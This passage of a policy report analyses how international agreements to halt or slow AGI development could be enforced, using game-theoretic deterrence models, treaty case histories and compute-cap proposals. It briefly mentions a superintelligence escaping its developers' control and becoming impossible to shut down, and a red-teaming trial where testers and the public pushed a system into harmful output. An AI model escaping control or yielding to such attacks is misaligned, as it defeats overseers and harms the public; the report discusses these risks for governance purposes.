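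For this reason, *q* should include only the cases in which others catch the cheater and act within the response window. If inspectors eventually discover 90 percent of secret projects, but only 30 percent before they succeed, then *q* is 30 percent. If the prize is 20 and a cheater caught in time loses its lead, the added penalty must be about 38. An official who used the 90 percent figure would conclude that no added penalty was necessary.

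Violations also differ in how far others can reverse them. A government can hand over a hidden stock of chips, and inspectors can stop a training run halfway. Nobody can withdraw a training method once other laboratories have learned it, or be sure of deleting every copy of a stolen model. A superintelligence that had escaped its developers' control might be impossible to shut down. Penalties are most useful against the early, reversible steps, while the violator still has something to lose. The length of that stage can change. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that during a pause, the time left to answer a secret advance shrinks as computing power grows.

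### When the rival may be racing too

So far the penalty only has to stop a state from cheating on a rival that complies. If the rival is racing, a state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. To make restraint the better choice here as well, the penalty has to fall on every racer, including one whose rival also races. With a certain penalty of 1.5, for example, a state's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
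|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Holding back is now better in both columns, so the state doesn't need to trust its rival. Any penalty above 1 has this effect if it is certain. If some racers escape punishment, the expected penalty *qL* must exceed 1.

Two states that are both racing cannot impose this penalty on each other, so it would have to come from an outside enforcer that can hurt both at once. A group of other states might be able to penalize the United States and China this way if both depended on the group for something essential.

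A pair without an outside enforcer can threaten only to resume racing. That threat can deter cheating, as shown above, but it leaves mutual racing as a second equilibrium. Suppose a state holds back while its rival races. With probability *q* it notices in time, joins the race and gets 1. Otherwise it gets 0. On average it gets *q*, which is less than the 1 it could have had by racing from the start. It will hold back only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. If *p* is that likelihood, the condition is

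*p ≥ (1 − q) / 2q*

Each state has to be at least 50 percent sure that the other will comply if the chance of detection is 50 percent, but only 12.5 percent sure if it is 80 percent. At the minimum detection chance of one third, each would have to be completely certain, so an agreement that only just meets the deterrence condition would be very fragile. Better detection makes cheating less attractive and also protects a state whose rival cheats.

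*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms in which the outcome depends on both detection and trust. Each firm races until it chooses to stop, and it cannot start again. Its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the delays are long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, which makes disaster certain. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, there can be both an equilibrium in which the two firms stop at once and one in which they race to disaster.

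Faster detection can make matters worse at these intermediate levels. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for confirmation before stopping, and if both wait, both keep racing. The problem disappears once detection is fast enough. Unlike the firms in the model, states could resume development after a pause, but they might be just as reluctant to stop first. A fixed date on which both must stop would reduce the temptation to wait. Fudenberg and Koh quote Amodei, who said in January 2026 that he would prefer a slowdown if everyone joined, but that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

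### Repeated play

Governments deal with one another for decades, so the threat to resume racing might seem strong enough without any other penalty. Suppose two states receive the payoffs above once a year. Both hold back until one of them cheats, and after that both race forever. The discount factor *δ* is the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. A state that complies gets 3 every year, while a cheater gets 4 once and 1 in each later year. Complying is at least as good when

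*3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ / (1 − δ)*

which simplifies to *δ ≥ 1/3*. This asks for very little patience. A government would have to care less than a third as much about next year as about this one before it cheated.

Dasdan gives a more general condition for cases in which others may miss a violation:

*(1 − δ) × G ≤ δ × q × v*

Here *G* is the gain from cheating once, and *v* is the difference between mutual restraint and mutual racing. In the example, *G* is 1 and *v* is 2. If the chance of detection falls to 25 percent, *δ* must be at least two thirds. With a prize of 20 and certain detection, *δ* must be at least about 0.89.

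Dasdan also proves that if others cannot push a cheater below the payoff of a mutual race and the simple threat cannot sustain permanent restraint, no other response to the same public alarms can. The proof does not cover false alarms or outside sanctions. Parties that fail the condition therefore have to find a penalty beyond the race itself, detect cheating more often, or change the payoffs.

This analysis fails if a single breakout gives a state a permanent, decisive advantage. The threat of punishment works because a cheater suffers in later years, but a state with such an advantage keeps its gains. If racing alone yields a payoff of 4 every year from then on, cheating is better than complying at any discount factor. Patience no longer helps, because a patient government also cares more about a permanent victory.

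Some breakouts would fail, so suppose one succeeds permanently with probability *w*, and otherwise the rival starts racing after a year. The condition is then *δ(1 − w) ≥ 1/3*. Even a government that cares about the future as much as the present will cheat unless breakouts fail at least a third of the time. With a prize of 20, they have to fail about 89 percent of the time. These are the same figures as for a single play in which a caught cheater loses its lead, so repeated play gives the parties no extra protection when one breakout can settle the contest.

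### An example with two companies

The condition is easier to apply to companies, because many of the costs are in money. The following figures are invented for illustration.

A careful AI company and a hasty one are about to release similar models. A rule requires safety tests before release, and each month of delay costs either company $500 million in profit. The careful company already has a testing team and needs four months, so complying costs it $2 billion. The hasty company would need six months, which would cost it $3 billion. Inspectors catch half of the companies that skip the tests.

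| Penalty | Loss if inspectors catch the hasty company | Expected loss | What the hasty company does | Which company is ahead, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | Skips the tests | Hasty, by $2 billion |
| Small fine | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | Skips the tests | Hasty, by $1.5 billion |
| Large fine | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | Skips the tests | Careful, by $0.5 billion |
| Loss of its licence for 15 months | $7.5 billion | $3.75 billion | Runs the tests | Careful, by $1 billion |
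| Loss of its chip supply | $10 billion | $5 billion | Runs the tests | Careful, by $1 billion |

The careful company gains the advantage once the expected penalty passes $2 billion, which is its own cost of compliance. The hasty company starts running the tests only when the expected penalty reaches $3 billion. Between these figures it keeps skipping them, although on average it ends up worse off than its rival. A regulator who wants both companies to run the tests therefore has to aim for an expected penalty of $3 billion, which means a loss of at least $6 billion for a company that gets caught.

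Suppose that skipping the tests also raises the hasty company's chance of building AGI first by 10 percentage points, and that the company values being first at $500 billion. Its expected gain from skipping the tests rises from $3 billion to $53 billion, so the loss has to be $106 billion. A fine cannot take more than the company owns, and investors might accept the risk of bankruptcy for a chance to be first. Losing a licence to sell models would not stop a company that planned to use its AGI internally. Losing its chips might stop it, if the cutoff came before the company had what it needed.

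### Punishing unsafe developers and rewarding safe ones

Companies may copy successful competitors instead of working out the best strategy for themselves. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies this with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. Teams race in pairs, and the first to finish wins a prize. In each round, a safe team pays a cost and moves one step forward, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves *s* steps. A team that was unsafe throughout loses everything with some probability, representing the risk of a disaster or setback.

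When the race is short and the prize is much larger than the income along the way, the outcome depends on that risk. The percentages are for unsafe teams that move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones.

| Risk to an unsafe team | Better for the teams as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/*s* (33%) | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| Between the two cutoffs | Safe development | Unsafe development |
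| Above 1 − 1/(3*s*) (78%) | Safe development | Safe development |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two unsafe teams with two safe ones. The unsafe pair finishes 1.5 times as fast, which is worth the risk if they keep the prize more than two-thirds of the time. The upper cutoff is higher because an unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. A regulator has a reason to intervene only between the two cutoffs.

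Han and colleagues also include teams that start out safe and then copy whatever their opponent did in the previous round. This reciprocity makes no difference in these short races, although it often sustains cooperation in repeated games. In much longer races, where income along the way outweighs the final prize, safe and reciprocating teams do better than unsafe ones. This fits the earlier result that the threat to stop cooperating is weak when a single victory decides the race.

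*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds safe teams that punish unsafe opponents by slowing them down, at some cost to their own speed. This makes unsafe development less common between the cutoffs. It can work even if the punisher loses as much speed as its opponent. In an extreme case both teams stop, nobody wins the prize, and safe development is favoured everywhere between the cutoffs. By contrast, taking away an unsafe team's income for each round in which it is caught leaves the results unchanged. In a short race for a large prize, then, cutting off a developer's chips should deter it more than a fine would.

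Punishment does harm when the risk is low. Below the lower cutoff, all the teams would be better off developing quickly, but punishment that sets the target back a lot and the punisher only a little still pushes them towards safe development. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards avoid this problem. In the model, some safe teams help other safe teams move faster, which again sets the helpers back. The helpers remain rare because safe teams that accept help without giving any do better, but the helpers still make it easier for safe development to replace unsafe development. Between the cutoffs, punishment usually works at least as well as rewards, unless help benefits the receiver much more than it sets back the helper. Han and colleagues suggest rewards when nobody knows the risk, and strong penalties when regulators can tell early that it is high.

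This advice will not settle the dispute over AGI, since people who disagree about racing also disagree about the risk. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent would regard strict penalties as over-regulation, and under the model's assumptions it would be right. But the model counts only the teams' own gains and losses. If a disaster would also harm people outside the race, penalties are justified at much lower levels of risk. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, adds that existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all race, which AI development may not be.

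Teams might also choose whether to be subject to punishment. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams that can promise each other to develop safely, where only those that break the promise face a penalty. Teams that refuse to promise may take risks freely, but most committed teams also take risks when facing a team that refused. This arrangement avoids over-regulation where the risk is low. Between the cutoffs, it produces more safe development than punishment alone, whether the other team or an outside institution punishes. But when punishment is inefficient, some teams make the promise and cheat. Voluntary commitment is also a poor fit for AGI if a state that never signed could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

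People may respond less to the size of a loss than these models imply. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback if the participant won or tied. Raising the maximum chance from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often participants chose unsafe development. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

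In a further, unplanned analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Participants also tended to choose it more often when they fell behind. They were individuals playing a short game, and the setback came by chance rather than as a punishment, so governments might behave differently. If governments behave similarly, raising an already severe penalty may achieve less than showing each side that it is not falling behind and that its rival is complying.

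## What past treaties show about enforcement

Treaties give more direct evidence of how governments behave than the players in a short experiment do. Governments have negotiated more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers have measured what some of them achieved.

### Whether treaties change what states do

The broadest test so far is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022). The team collected 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. They searched 24,096 records to find the 224, according to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders.

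Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties in other fields, including the environment, human rights and security, mostly did not. Some may have made matters worse. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably led to more child labour, according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

Hoffman and colleagues also looked at the features that drafters can choose, and found that outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms showed any potential to make treaties more effective. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's advice to policymakers, says only that enforcement "could lead to" better results.

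Caution is warranted because states choose which treaties to join, and governments may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. Punishment is also unusually easy politically in trade, because a government that retaliates with tariffs pleases some of its own producers. "Enforcement" can also include weak measures. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a published plan for a review of this kind, lists "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties. Embarrassment will not stop a government that expects AGI to make it dominant. Quantitative evaluations also work best when many states have joined a treaty, so they provide little evidence about agreements between two or three rivals.

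Hoffman and colleagues found signs that successful treaties work through socialisation and shared norms more than through slow legal processes. If so, a penalty may matter partly because it shows a government what others will not accept.

### Managing violations or punishing them

Scholars debated the value of penalties long before anyone pooled the evidence. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They reasoned that a government that spends years negotiating a treaty usually makes sure the treaty serves its interests. Officials then follow the rules by routine, because reassessing every obligation would take too much effort. Chayes and Chayes cite a survey of two centuries of American foreign policy in which the political scientist Robert Keohane found only forty interesting cases where the United States faced a serious question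 of whether to keep an inconvenient commitment.

Chayes and Chayes trace most violations to unclear wording, to states' lack of capacity, and to the time that social and economic changes take. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for instance, required the two superpowers to put new early-warning radars on the edge of their territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which the treaty arguably allowed. The United States did not react, and the Soviet Union then built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes regard this radar as the only clear violation among the many that American officials alleged each year. They consider sanctions "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy", and would rather clarify the rules and help states that cannot meet them.

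Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties, but deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary. They compare states to a school orchestra that gives up most of its rehearsals and still plays few wrong notes, because it has switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose treaties they expect to keep. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention that members of the international whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

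Downs and colleagues judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, many famous agreements were shallow. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The second, in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues make the same criticism of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

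A model of two states with tariffs of 100 percent shows why deeper agreements need heavier penalties. Both states gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if it cheats while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a threat to suspend the agreement for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even a threat to end it forever can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent. As in the deterrence condition, the penalty has to match the violator's gain, which may differ from the victim's loss.

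Some deep agreements fit this theory poorly. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and START substantially cut their strategic arsenals, yet neither treaty had much provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties. This is plausible, but a similar reply could explain away almost any deep agreement that states kept without penalties.

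Trade agreements give better evidence about enforcement. Under the old world trade rules, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation almost automatic.

Japan systematically and often secretly violated the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, and its successor agreements. The cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced, a gap that unclear treaty wording cannot explain. The United States missed most of the violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about. The causes of noncompliance that Chayes and Chayes propose also do not explain the record of the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution well. Its rules were clear, its members had enough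 time, and those with more political capacity did not comply better.

An AGI agreement would be about as deep as an agreement can be, because it would require states to give up what some of their leaders regard as a decisive advantage. Downs and colleagues have the better argument here. States' good record of complying with treaties they had little reason to break is not evidence that they would comply with a lightly enforced ban on AGI.

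Chayes and Chayes are more helpful on violations by companies. A state can comply with a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by not conducting any, but to reduce sulphur dioxide it has to regulate power stations and drivers. Limits on AI would likewise require governments to regulate companies. A government might need months to pass the necessary rules, and a company might exceed a limit on training compute because the treaty was vague about what counted. A penalty heavy enough to deter a breakout would be far too severe for such a mistake. An agreement therefore needs a quick procedure for settling doubtful cases before anyone imposes the heavy penalties, with a deadline so that a violator cannot use it to gain time.

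### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, then including the Soviet Union, can veto action. The United States gave up little by joining, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969.

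The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly developed drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States questioned Moscow about the outbreak but never formally complained to the Security Council. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

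The United States and its allies could have punished the Soviet Union outside the treaty, by restricting trade or refusing other agreements, but for years they lacked proof. Once they had Pasechnik's account, they pressed Moscow in private, partly because a public accusation might have weakened Mikhail Gorbachev and endangered talks on nuclear weapons, which mattered more to them.

Inspections might have reassured the Soviet side as well. Ken Alibek, a senior official in Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were hiding their own programme until he toured their sites in 1991. The convention's members tried to add inspections afterwards, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect companies' secrets. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026), states would still find it difficult to agree on new obligations.

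AI development has much in common with the biological research covered by the Biological Weapons Convention. Civilian laboratories do most of the work, the same equipment has harmless uses, and companies have secrets to protect. The main difference is how much a country could gain by cheating. The Soviet Union violated the convention for some 17 years without gaining a decisive advantage, so its rivals could tolerate not knowing whether it was complying. A country that secretly violated an AGI agreement might gain such an advantage.

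The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stockpiles and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who also visit civilian chemical plants. Members may not trade certain chemicals with states that have not joined. By 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. A private industry accepted international inspectors, which is encouraging for an AI agreement, although most armies had already lost interest in chemical weapons by then.

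Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 only under threat of an American attack, after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus that August. Within a year it handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction, but it kept some back. Sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) held the Syrian government responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this penalty probably mattered little to a government that had been fighting a civil war for ten years.

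Only states with armed forces within reach of Syria could do more, and doing so was risky. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018 after another chemical attack. They kept the strikes small because Russian troops were in the country. Syrian officials cooperated fully with inspectors only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

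So inspectors and a credible threat removed most of a known stockpile, but neither prevented Syria from hiding the rest. The remaining sarin killed people but did not endanger the states that had made the threat, while a hidden remnant of an AGI project might. Those states also risked little by threatening a country as weak as Syria was in 2013, whereas the United States and China would each risk a nuclear war by threatening the other in the same way.

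### North Korea and Iran

The Non-Proliferation Treaty provides for inspectors, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can report a violator to the Security Council, which can punish it. The treaty also lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency indicated that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When inspectors asked to visit two suspected waste sites the next year, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision after talks with the United States, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials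 accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and declared in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. The Security Council did not punish it for leaving, and imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

China could have applied the most pressure because it was North Korea's main supplier of fuel and food. But if the regime had collapsed, China might have faced a flood of refugees and American troops near its border. An American attack would have put Seoul at risk of North Korean artillery fire. Neither country was willing to take these risks, even though they had more than 13 years between the first warning and the first nuclear test.

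Frontier AI moves much faster than that. A notice period of three months would use up half of the six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimated. The same exit clause would also let a state gather chips and expertise as a member in good standing and then leave lawfully. An AGI agreement would have to attach consequences to withdrawal itself, and the other parties would have to agree on them in advance.

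Iran is still a member, but punishment there has hindered inspection. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026), and the United States joined the attacks later that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency.

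The board reported Iran to the Security Council only on 9 September 2026, some 15 months after its finding. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to three, with eight abstentions. Iran's foreign ministry replied that the alleged violations resulted from the attacks. The report to the Council itself carries no penalty, and Russia and China can veto any new penalty. Britain, France and Germany had already moved to restore older UN sanctions in September 2025, but Russia and China do not recognise those sanctions.

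In November 2026, Iran was refusing to discuss inspections while the American president threatened further attacks. Inspectors had not visited the bombed sites or checked Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium since June 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Their most recent inspection in Iran was at the Bushehr power plant in September 2026.

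Iran may yet follow North Korea in leaving the NPT. Members of its parliament submitted a withdrawal bill in September (Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026)), and on 15 November a senior member still called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)). Melnikova (2026) wrote in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* that Russia and China do not support the idea.

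The states that punished Iran have suffered for it, and so have others. Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) noted that the United States was still at war there in October 2026. In September, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader had said that Iran would keep the Strait of Hormuz, one of the world's main oil routes, closed until the American and Israeli leaders lost power. He called this the first stage of Iran's retaliation, according to Iran International's *Iran will keep Hormuz closed until Trump falls from power* (2026).

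Inspectors have known less about Iran's nuclear programme since the strikes, however much damage the strikes did. The same could happen after an attack on data centres, and model weights are far easier to move and hide than uranium. If the parties want inspectors to stay after a violation, they need some penalties that the violator can end by letting the inspectors work.

### Threats that work leave few traces

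*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) finds that sanctions have discouraged states from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when the US Congress passed laws that made sanctions against states seeking these weapons much more likely. It also finds that sanctions have not stopped programmes already under way. Miller argues that sanctions look almost useless only when they are judged by states such as North Korea and Iran, which the threat of sanctions failed to deter.

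A selection effect can make enforcement look pointless when it is working well. Suppose ten governments are considering building nuclear weapons, and eight of them rely on the United States for trade and protection. Those eight give up the idea because they expect sanctions. The other two have little to lose, so they go ahead and continue even after the United States sanctions them. Someone who counts only the sanctions that were imposed will see two failures in two attempts, although the threat of sanctions stopped eight of the ten governments.

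Miller supports the argument with a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000. Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile. The decline may have other causes. States that depend on the United States often have its protection, so they have less need of a bomb. But South Korea and Taiwan, which Miller studied in detail, both started programmes despite their ties to Washington and gave them up under American pressure.

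A threat of this kind works only if the enforcer is willing to carry it out. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear programme. Two years later it resumed the aid because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and Pakistan went on to build nuclear weapons.

A state must also be able to avoid sanctions by complying. Miller (2019) recommends that governments grant prompt, substantial relief once a state accepts a bargain, and not withhold it over unrelated disputes. American politics makes such promises hard to believe. In a discussion of Miller's book published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, one contributor notes that presidents are tempted to abandon commitments made by the other party, as Trump did with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under the deterrence condition, a state that expects to suffer whether or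 not it complies faces no penalty for cheating.

Dependence on foreign suppliers can also help inspectors. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) finds that states with civilian nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek weapons. Their power programmes attract monitoring and rely on supplies that other countries can withhold. Most states that want advanced AI will similarly depend on foreign chips or models, and the threat of losing them could keep many from starting their own AGI projects.

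The United States and China are a much harder case for sanctions. Each has a large economy and its own AI industry, so neither depends on the other as Taiwan depended on Washington. Their companies are also already far along in AI development. Miller found that sanctions failed against insulated states and against programmes that had already begun. A threat of sanctions would have to cover something they still needed for building AGI.

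## What to prohibit and until when

The United States and China must agree on what counts as a violation before they can threaten to punish each other for one. With a precise rule, inspectors will catch more violators and wrongly accuse fewer compliant states. The choice of rule also determines how much a government gives up by complying, and therefore how much it can gain by cheating. Most proposals take one of three forms.

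| Obligation | What a violation is | How clearly others can recognise it | What compliance costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety measures | Skipping a test or safeguard | Clearly if a test is missing, poorly if it was inadequate | Money, and some months of delay for each system |
| Verified slowdown | Exceeding a ceiling that rises over time, or hiding chips or research | Only as clearly as the parties define the current ceiling | The chance of a large lead, and most trade secrets |
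| Halt before AGI or superintelligence | Training above a fixed limit, or doing forbidden research | Clearly for large training runs, poorly for research | Everything that more capable general AI would bring while the halt lasts |

### Safety measures without a limit on capability

The least demanding kind of agreement lets developers build systems of any capability if they take certain precautions. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes that the two presidents sign a treaty "stipulating that no unsafe AI may be developed". Almost any government could accept that wording, because it does not define "unsafe".

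To make such a rule enforceable, the parties would have to replace the word "unsafe" with tests, but a system can pass a test and still be dangerous. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a trial in which paid testers tried to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. In 3,000 total hours of work, none of them succeeded in all ten, but several members of the public did so within five days of the system being opened to them. A developer could therefore run a required test honestly and still release a system that is easy to misuse. Inspectors can confirm that the developer ran the test, but judging whether the test was good enough is much harder.

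Governments could instead forbid particular capabilities. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged them to agree on clear and verifiable limits of this kind by the end of 2026. Finke's examples include systems that can replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level without human help. A ban on these would target the danger more directly than a list of tests does. But nobody yet has definitions that a developer couldn't get around, and a developer may learn what a system can do only after training it.

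Controls imposed just before release also come too late to slow frontier development, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. A company could obey every rule about release and still reach AGI first by using its best systems internally.

Safety measures are nevertheless the easiest obligation to enforce. Governments can comply and keep racing, so they give up little, and moderate penalties may be enough, as in the earlier example of the two companies. But a government that thinks the race itself is the danger will want more than safety measures.

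### A halt enforced through computing power

The most detailed proposal for a halt is the draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only approved methods. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

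The upper limit is low enough to make it illegal to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting it too high could be disastrous. The parties could change it later. People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

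Counting operations directly is difficult, so the draft also controls the chips that perform them. Any site with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be monitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. Inspectors could therefore ignore small clusters and concentrate on large ones, which are expensive and hard to hide.

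A training run violates the limit if it uses more than 10^24 operations. This is about as clear as a violation of an AI agreement could be, because nobody has to decide whether the resulting model is safe. For the same reason, the limit also stops harmless models.

The draft allows chips and chip factories to remain, which makes compliance easier but leaves less time to respond to a violation. A country that openly broke the agreement could immediately use its existing data centres for training. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the parties also dismantled the chips and the supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose the more permissive approach so that existing AI could still be used, and are relying on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules.

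### Why the halt also covers research

A cap on computing power becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If this continues for *t* years, a run at the lower threshold is as good as one at the original upper threshold when

*10^22 × 3^t = 10^24*

which gives *t* = log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. By then, anyone with 16 H100s could spend a week training a model that would have required a run at the very edge of the ban when the agreement began. To prevent this by tightening the chip limit alone, the parties would have to lower it from 16 chips to about five after one year, and to less than one after three. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

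The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until the lower threshold matches the original upper one |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 30-fold | 1.4 |

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2. At the threefold rate, that equals 1.8 years of progress, so another discovery of the same size would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that the thresholds would be irrelevant.

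The draft therefore prohibits research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the cap effective. They expect enforcement to be manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers.

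The restrictions on research are the least precise part of the draft. A large training run uses a measurable amount of electricity and hardware, but a forbidden idea may fit on a page of notes. A better training method for a permitted medical model may also work for a general one. Attaching the heaviest penalties to research would therefore risk punishing many honest states. It would be safer to handle research first through the procedure for doubtful cases and save the heaviest penalties for large training runs.

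### How long the draft's assumptions would hold

The threefold rate is an average over past years, and it could rise, for instance if AI systems took over much of the research. If, in an extreme case, seven years of improvement at the threefold rate came in a single year, the 4.2 years would shrink to about seven months. Negotiators who copied the draft's thresholds should therefore not count on having four years.

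A halt would itself slow the improvement, because researchers could no longer test ideas in large training runs. How much it would slow depends on how many improvements can be found at small scale. Supporters of a halt disagree with supporters of a slowdown about this.

The draft also assumes that existing models are safe to keep using. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can automate much of AI research, limits on training are not enough, because the model can look for more efficient methods while it runs. The parties would then have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require much more intrusive inspections. In the July 2026 interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who formerly worked at OpenAI, gave a median estimate that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right,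 governments have about two years left in which an agreement as simple as the draft would work.

### A slowdown until 2040

Kokotajlo's own proposal, Plan A, would let development continue under supervision. *AI 2040* (2026), which he wrote with colleagues at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, sets it out as a year-by-year scenario and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would have arrived in 2030 without an agreement. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government makes only good decisions in the scenario, while other countries behave realistically.

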